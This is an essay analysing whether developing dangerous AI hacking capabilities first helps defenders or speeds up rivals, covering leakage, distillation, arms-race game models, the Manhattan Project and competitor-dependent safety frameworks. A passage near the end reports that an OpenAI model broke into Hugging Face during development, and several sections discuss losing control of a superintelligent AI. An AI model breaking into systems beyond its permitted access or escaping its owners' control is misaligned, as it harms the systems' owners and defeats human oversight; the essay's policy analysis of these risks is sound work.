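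The 2001 anthrax letters may have been the work of a defender's employee. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

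A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but not conclusive, and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of the mutations that linked the spores to the flask might have arisen independently in another culture, and the investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

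If the FBI was right about Ivins, research meant to protect people against anthrax gave him both the material and the expertise for an attack. Software companies can supervise their users better, because they can record every request to a model running on their own machines. But an insider who copied the model's weights could give them to any number of people, and the model itself would supply much of the skill. Ivins, by contrast, would have had only a limited quantity of spores and would have needed rare skills to grow and dry them.

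### Knowledge that leaves with people and papers

A researcher who changes jobs still knows which methods worked and which failed, and both kinds of knowledge can spare the new employer months of experiments. Contracts and secrecy rules slow the spread of this knowledge, but they cannot make anyone forget it. Some employees also take confidential material. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

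Published papers spread methods without any hiring. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI cites this as an example of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one group's success persuades others that the goal is worth the effort. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power.

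A developer that announces a result reveals that it is possible, even if it publishes nothing else. Chinese readers of Anthropic's April announcement learned that a general-purpose model could write exploits for well-tested software. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the founder of the Chinese security company 360, who called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not leave it solely in American hands.

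A rival who knows only that something is possible still has to find a method, obtain the chips and run the training. The training alone might take three months. Epoch points out that American companies also learn from their rivals, by hiring their staff and reading Chinese papers, so copied methods do not necessarily close the gap.

### Two dates

These channels matter only if they deliver the capability before attackers would have built it themselves. Suppose attackers would do so, without help, *I* months from now. The defender builds it after *D* months, and it leaks by the fastest channel *l* months after that. Attackers then get the capability at time

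*T* = min(*I*, *D* + *l*).

The defender's decision to build has brought the danger forward by *I* − *T* months. As long as the defender builds before the attackers could, the head start is *T* − *D* months. With a defender who builds immediately (*D* = 0) and a leakage time of six months, the result depends on *I*:

| Attackers would build it alone after | They actually get it after | Danger brought forward by | Head start |
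|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 0 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 60 months | 6 months | 54 months | 6 months |

If attackers are five months away, building first helps the defender and adds almost no risk, at least from misuse. If they are two years away, the defender gets a six-month head start but faces the danger 18 months sooner. The head start is almost the same in both cases, so a successful defence during those months does not show that building first was wise.

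Better security lengthens the head start and brings the danger forward by less. With *I* at 24 months, raising the leakage time from six months to twelve doubles the head start, and the danger arrives 12 months early instead of 18. Waiting also helps if *I* is long. With a six-month leakage time, a defender who waited 18 months before building would still get a six-month head start without bringing the danger forward. But the defender would need to know *I*. If attackers were really ten months away, the defender who waited would finish eight months after them.

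People who disagree about building first often disagree about *I* without saying so. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" implies that *I* is short. Critics who say nobody can steal what does not exist assume that *I* is long enough for theft or copying to matter.

### How far away were the attackers?

Public estimates of how long China will take to match Mythos cluster between a few months and a year. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has similar capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) reported in June that the United States had at most six to twelve months before Beijing gained access to a comparable model. The Financial Times opinion article *China's own Mythos is coming* put the best Chinese models about seven months behind. Jie Tang, a co-founder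 of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*).

The predictions were about right. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI called Moonshot's model the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. Criminals who couldn't train such a model themselves could now use one. In July, ChinaTalk's writers had disagreed about whether China would allow such a release. One put the chance of a controlled release like Project Glasswing at 65 per cent, and another thought the government would most likely keep the first such model for itself.

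However, these estimates are about *T*, the date when attackers get the capability in a world where American companies have already built it. They are little help in estimating *I*. A seven-month gap could mean that Chinese developers would have needed seven months on their own, or that they would have needed two years but saved most of that time by copying. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if the American models had never existed.

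This is awkward for people who want both to build first and to stop distillation. In its February post, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The *Financial Times* article makes a similar claim about American chips and data. The more China's progress depends on American technology, the longer China would have taken alone, and the weaker the argument that the danger was coming anyway. Lambert's doubts about distillation fit the case for building first better than the US government's accusations do.

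A rough calculation suggests the scale of distillation's benefit, though Lambert thinks it would be hard to express in months. Suppose distillation cuts the computing power a rival needs to a third, which is one reading of Epoch's "several-fold". If the rival's computing power and the efficiency of its methods together grow threefold a year, losing distillation would set it back a year. If they grow sixfold, the delay would be about seven months. Adding either delay to the seven months Moonshot actually took would put *I* at roughly 14 to 19 months after Anthropic's announcement. The growth rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out published methods, job changes and the effect of seeing a rival succeed. Accounting for these would lengthen *I* further.

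The answer also depends on which companies would have held back. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved at long cyberattacks by a margin that AISI ranks, along with Mythos Preview's, among the largest it has seen. If only Anthropic had held back, Chinese companies could have distilled OpenAI's model and read about its results, so they might have lost very little time. If no American company had built such a model, Chinese companies would have had nothing of that strength to copy. Each American company can therefore plausibly say that holding back alone would hardly have delayed attackers, even if the companies together brought the danger forward by a year.

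## Why one side's lead can make others hurry

A defender that builds a dangerous capability first can lead attackers to build it sooner, even if nothing leaks. The estimate of *I*, the time attackers would need to build a capability unaided, was based on their working at the same pace whatever the defender did. But a rival that sees itself falling behind may spend more, take more risks and finish sooner. Suppose an unhurried rival would need 24 months and the defender's security would prevent leaks for 18, giving the defender an 18-month head start. If alarm at the defender's progress makes the rival work twice as fast, the rival would finish in 12 months, and the head start would shrink by a third.

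### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations have studied this reaction, called the security dilemma, since the early Cold War. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the lack of any authority above the groups that fear each other. Without such an authority, each group has to protect itself, and the cycle can start even if nobody wants a conflict.

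The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), observing that many of the ways a state protects itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows, by contrast, alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. British leaders saw clearly that Germany's new fleet threatened them, but often overlooked that Germany could see their own fleet as a threat.

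Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining these two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: states arm quickly, and each looks like an aggressor | States still alarm each other, but need fewer arms to feel safe |
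| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may still pay | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

A general-purpose AI model belongs in the top row because the same model, data centre and staff can repair software or break into it, and switching between them takes only new instructions. If Carlini and colleagues are right that the same improvements produced both skills in Mythos Preview, a government could not reassure its rivals by building only the defensive skill.

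Other countries can observe some uses of a model more easily than they can judge its purpose. When Anthropic reports a flaw in Linux and the maintainers publish a patch, Chinese users can install it too. One side's defence then protects the other, which is the opposite of a security dilemma. Air filters and hardware security keys also threaten nobody. But a rival that sees a thousand published patches still cannot know whether an intelligence agency has kept ten other flaws for itself.

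The balance between attack and defence depends on the target. A country whose power stations rely on old equipment that nobody can switch off has more reason to fear a rival's new model. Fixing that equipment could therefore ease the rivalry, which training a stronger model would not do.

AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states can count planes and missiles, while tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments can therefore disagree widely about who is ahead. Each might hurry because it thinks it is behind, or both might enter a war expecting to win.

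### How a race erodes caution

A small mathematical model shows how competition can make developers careless even when all of them would prefer to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five ingredients:

- Each team has a *capability*, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks.
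- Each team chooses a level of *safety*, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- There are *n* teams.
- *Hostility*, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

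Suppose two fully hostile teams (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) with *µ* = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so this lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams make the cut.

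As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The cuts stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain from a further cut, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, equals the loss. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would be if both had stayed completely safe.

In general, teams without information choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The table gives the results of the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for this case and for three variations, each with one factor changed.

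| Chance of disaster when teams know | Nobody's capability | Their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams, as above | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the danger, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

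Surprisingly, information about capability raises the risk in the model. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking chances, and a leader that knows a rival is close risks losing its lead if it is careful. Public rankings that show one country a few months behind another might have this effect. But the model does not cover information about whether rivals are keeping a promise to be careful, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

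The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. This may suit superintelligence, but it fits AI that can hack badly, since the second company to build such a system can still use it to patch software. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Abiri disputes this, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. Some precautions cost money instead. Anthropic lost sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, but that did not obviously slow its research. The teams in the model also cannot copy each other. If they could, a lead would be worth less, and teams would have less reason to cut safety to get one.

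### When racing is the best reply

In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if only it built one, but would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built railways, both would spend a good deal of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis, who quotes it, noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

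Advocates of an AI race usually consider the possibility that neither side races, but they think it cannot last because they see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from this picture and revise its payoffs in stages. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's mirror them.

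| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A race is worth less to both sides because haste raises several risks, including misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control that nobody decides on. Solving alignment would deal with only some of these risks, and haste leaves less time to solve it. If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives.

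The paper then assigns a lower value to racing alone. A small lead might not let anyone dominate, because an AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly worse. Keeping a large enough lead would require preventing theft and sabotage. Finally, the paper assigns a higher value to mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

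Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant strategy at the third stage. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing still scores at least as well as restraint there. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores higher. Restraint first becomes the better choice at the fourth stage, where it scores 5 against a restrained rival and racing scores 3. The two authors want readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. But the order is disputed too, since anyone who thinks a lone racer could secure lasting dominance will reject the last two rows.

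The game in the last row is a *stag hunt*, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Nobody has a reason to leave unless they suspect that someone else will. A hunter who voices that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave, so the suspicion becomes more justified.

A lead could make others hurry without changing anyone's real interests. A country that races signals to its rivals that it expects a race and that they may have to catch up to stay safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think a policy of racing could cause the race that the country expected. They leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they doubt that any rival is that certain to race.

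### The Manhattan Trap

Some people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence propose a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind that proposal, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

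If an AI project could give one side a decisive advantage, a rival that is losing has good reason to attack before the project succeeds. An American AI able to disable China's nuclear weapons would leave China at America's mercy, so a limited strike on data centres might look safer to Beijing than waiting. Weak security would let China steal the research and erase the lead, but good security would give it more reason to attack by removing that way of keeping pace.

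Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader could avoid this danger in only three circumstances. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The project might be secret, but its buildings and power consumption would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but that would mean the race is close and nobody has time to be careful.

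Even without a war, the leader might lose control of its AI. The technology would have to improve very suddenly to give one state a decisive advantage, because others could match or interrupt slower progress. A sudden jump would also leave developers the least time to learn how to control the new system, and an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, so the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

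Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers face a stag hunt, which they call a *trust dilemma*. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above one in nine. With the final payoffs from *Against racing to AGI*, *p* would have to exceed one in three. These payoffs are invented, but they show that the more both sides gain from mutual restraint, the less certain they have to be of each other, which is why inspections need not be perfect.

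A government may still prefer to build. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results they consider just as bad. The first risk is smaller, so they build. But the second depends partly on what the United States does. If American restraint and a system of inspections cut it to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

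The case for racing also depends on whether defeat is as bad as losing control. Compton, who set the acceptable risk for the first atomic test, thought it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he was right, racing could be the wrong response even to a rival that is certain to race.

The trap does not apply to everyone who wants to build first. A company that gives software maintainers a hacking model six months before criminals have one is not seeking a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman concede that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is much stronger against a policy of always staying ahead of what any attacker could have, because that policy has no stopping point short of superintelligence.

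I am also less optimistic than they are about inspections. They cite research suggesting that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it is not widely used across the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both. In 2026, however, the most dangerous hacking models were also commercial programming tools, and both skills were developed in the same data centres. Inspectors might manage to count chips, but they would find it much harder to work out what the next commercial model will be able to do.

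### What a large lead can buy

The model of Armstrong and colleagues also contains the best argument for a lead. When teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the gap, Δ, between it and the second team:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the teams are fully hostile and the gap is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team could overtake by being more reckless and still have some chance of success. At 0.2, the second team would have to give up safety completely to catch up, which would make disaster certain, so it doesn't try. With a gap of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. A large lead therefore lets the leader be more cautious and discourages followers from taking desperate risks. Reducing hostility has a similar effect. If hostility, *e*, falls from 1 to 0.5, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4.

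Jervis concludes that states with a margin of safety can more easily trust others, and history offers some support for this. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor's plans to become clear before acting, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours on every side, so it had to respond to every disturbance, often by interfering in other countries. A strong country may also deter an attack because the attacker expects to lose.

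Supporters of a lead add that restraint by one country may only change who is in front. If a rival is already racing, most of the dangers of a race exist anyway, and the country that holds back loses its influence over how the technology develops. Safety researchers may also need the strongest models, both to study and to use as assistants. These arguments are strong if the rival has already decided to race, but much weaker if it is still deciding and watching what others do.

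A lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. In the Armstrong model, the leader gets its advantage by chance, without giving up any safety. A country that gets ahead by skimping on precautions has already given up some of the safety it wanted from the lead, and if it keeps racing to preserve the gap, it never gains any. When American officials argued over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that even a Soviet lead would not put America in danger. Supporters replied that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

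Jervis also warned that a state which becomes safe by overpowering others gives them a reason to arm. He thought a state was best placed when it could survive being cheated but could not use its safety to threaten anyone. For AI, well-maintained software, tested backups and power stations that can run without the internet fit that description better than a model that nobody else has.

### Sabotage instead of speed

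A rival that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Other states have a reason to stop a superintelligent AI project because its builder could lose control of the AI, endangering every state, or keep control and leave the others at its mercy. Sabotaging the project may also be much easier than matching it. Their methods would range from covert tampering that spoils a training run to strikes on data centres.

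Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leaders have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these examples are better evidence that fear of a rival's breakthrough leads to plans for sabotage than that states carry them out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless work in the other's data centres. They think this could change if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

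Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the threat stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. Critics doubt that this would be enough, because in a crisis a government might wrongly conclude that a data centre was training a dangerous model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that are easy to find and hit, so the threat could delay development but probably not halt it permanently.

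The threat of sabotage also requires a project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. Their condition conflicts with the case for defensive AI. A developer whose models find and fix every flaw in its own network protects its weights from thieves, but it also stops rivals from hacking it, which is their mildest means of sabotage, and leaves them with missiles.

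### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began as a defensive race. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, had drafted most of it. Nobody in America could be sure how far German scientists had got, and the prospect of Hitler having the only atomic bomb justified great risk and expense. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

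By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening America's position against the Soviet Union.

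The Manhattan Project also helped to create the Soviet programme that replaced Germany's as its rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He took the silence as a sign of secret work and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American design, and after Hiroshima Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949, ending America's monopoly after four years. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

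This does not show that starting the project was a mistake, because given what people knew in 1939, waiting to find out whether Germany could build a bomb would have been a serious gamble. But the work continued with troublingly little debate after its original justification had gone. Anyone who justifies a programme by pointing to an approaching rival should check regularly how close the rival is, and decide in advance what to do if that changes.

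The comparison between the atomic bomb and AI fails in several ways, not all of which favour the critics. Germany turned out to be years from a bomb, while Chinese developers matched Mythos within months, perhaps partly by copying. A hacking model can also fix the flaws that another would exploit, whereas the atomic bomb did nothing to make cities less vulnerable to atomic bombs.

Other differences make AI harder to contain. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took years and an enormous industrial effort. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Companies also sell AI to the public, so rivals can study a model and train their own on its outputs without placing a spy inside the company. And AI development has no clear endpoint like the first successful bomb test, so a government that is afraid of falling behind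 always has another model to build.

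## Whether defensive work has sped up rivals so far

Flerov's appeal to Stalin is good evidence that one side's secret work hurried the other, because he gave the American silence as his reason. For AI, the equivalent would be a change in a rival's plan, timing or budget that the rival attributes to the leader's work. The change must also not have been under way already. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so a model released a few weeks after a competitor's was almost certainly in development before the competitor's came out. Finally, the leader must have acted for safety or defence. If a company hurries because a competitor's chatbot is taking its customers, that is not evidence for or against the argument for building first.

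Rivals' explanations for speeding up can be misleading. A company might blame a competitor for something it wanted to do anyway, and an intelligence agency that did speed up in response to a rival would probably keep quiet about it.

### Two companies founded so that others would not go first

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. It also worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could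 become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views, the company argued that some safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers needed access to them. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and then began deploying it.

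So fear of what others might build helped create two of the world's leading AI developers. It is harder to show that their safety rationale then sped up anyone else. The *New York Times* reported that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 and moved staff onto AI products in response to ChatGPT, a consumer product that threatened Google's search business. That was a clear reaction to a rival, but OpenAI's safety argument did not require it to release a chatbot.

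### OpenAI after Mythos Preview

The announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic presented the model as a tool for defenders, and other developers responded within days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence that Mythos Preview caused it |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified defenders | None, since it came first |
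| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber and expands the programme | Timing, though OpenAI gave another reason |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber | Weak, since the underlying model takes months to build |
| 24 June | The Chinese company 360 announces its own vulnerability-finding tools | Strong, since 360 called them an answer to Mythos |
| July | Reports that Chinese officials discussed restricting access to Chinese models | Timing |
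| September | China's state security minister names Mythos as a threat | Strong for alarm, but he announced no new programme |

Journalists called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI said the model was meant to prepare for "increasingly more capable models from OpenAI over the next few months" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It was a version of the existing GPT-5.4 adjusted to refuse fewer security requests, so OpenAI could have rushed it out in response to Anthropic. But the February programme shows that OpenAI already intended to give defenders special access.

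The competition may have widened access more than it sped up training. Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations outside its main partners use Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and wanted its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By the following week, OpenAI was also briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Restricting a capability delays attackers less if another developer soon offers something similar to many more people.

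GPT-5.5 was roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and defenders had it a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI must have started work on it before that announcement. The two companies seem to have been approaching the same capability independently, which supports the claim that somebody else would have built it anyway.

By October, OpenAI was itself arguing for a head start. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI might favour defenders, and urged governments to act before it closed.

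OpenAI's actions in August suggest the opposite. It paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, after its own model had broken into Hugging Face and it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Even during this slowdown, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

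### China

The Chinese security company 360 comes closest to meeting the test. On 24 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it presented what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, a capability it thought China could not do without (AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, had his own reason to sound alarmed, since 360 sells security software. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, noted that it was unclear how anyone could verify the company's claims. Eleven weeks is enough to build software around an existing model, but hardly enough to train a comparable model from scratch. 360 may therefore have sped up or just renamed work it had already started.

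Other Chinese organisations also reacted. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and state universities reorganising both their defensive and offensive work. This looks like the security dilemma described in the previous section, though the outlet is minor and some of the reorganisation may have begun before April.

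The Chinese government's known reactions were mostly about protection. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reported that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models. If that report is right, Beijing's response included a policy of denial much like Washington's. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an unusual official article on six dangers of AI that named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He gave no sign of a new budget or deadline.

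Anthropic's way of releasing Mythos may have made the alarm worse. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared it as a closed American model that China could not use. Chinese defenders could install the patches from Project Glasswing, but they couldn't use the model to search their own software for flaws. An ordinary commercial release might have worried the officials less, although it would also have helped attackers.

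The evidence that rivals have sped up is weakest for the companies that matter most, Moonshot and Z.ai. Both were trying to catch up with American models long before April, and had commercial reasons to. Moonshot also said it removed cyber-related data from its latest model's training, which would be an odd choice for a company rushing to match Mythos at hacking.

### The Pentagon's race

American officials described AI as a race three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth called the military's adoption of AI "a race" "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. The unclassified text refers to "adversaries" but does not name a rival country or cite anything one had done. The best-known phrases, "AI arms race" and "overmatch", come from one sentence about designing military systems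 with replaceable parts so the armed forces can update them at commercial speed.

The memorandum did change plans and deadlines. It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including AI agents for managing battles and a scheme to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and required a first demonstration of each within six months. It also told officials to treat testing, certification and contracting rules as possible obstacles and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. But Hegseth attributed this acceleration to presidential policy and American companies' progress, so it is weak evidence that a rival's defensive work made the Pentagon hurry.

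The Pentagon's purchasing terms could make AI companies hurry. Hegseth made a 30-day deadline for delivering new models a primary criterion for future purchases. He also wanted models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts. These terms put companies at a disadvantage if they release models slowly or restrict their use. By April, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, but the NSA was testing the company's Mythos model, according to Axios.

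The language spread through the armed forces. In the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the Air Force department's chief data and AI officer called data and AI the foundation of "strategic overmatch". The department also linked its plans to Hegseth's slogan "Speed Wins".

Companies and officials also cite each other. Hegseth cited the companies' pace as the reason for a military race. Amodei, in his September essay, agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never makes clear what China would have to lead in. One country could have the better model while the other had more factories, drones or engineers. Without a specific capability in mind, neither a company nor a government can tell when it has done enough to defend itself.

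### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The major AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will test their models and what safeguards dangerous models need. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include provisions that depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of these provisions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own provisions over the next six months.

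| Framework | Situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic loses a significant lead in highly capable models | Its promise to delay lapses |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google can count this in favour of releasing its own |

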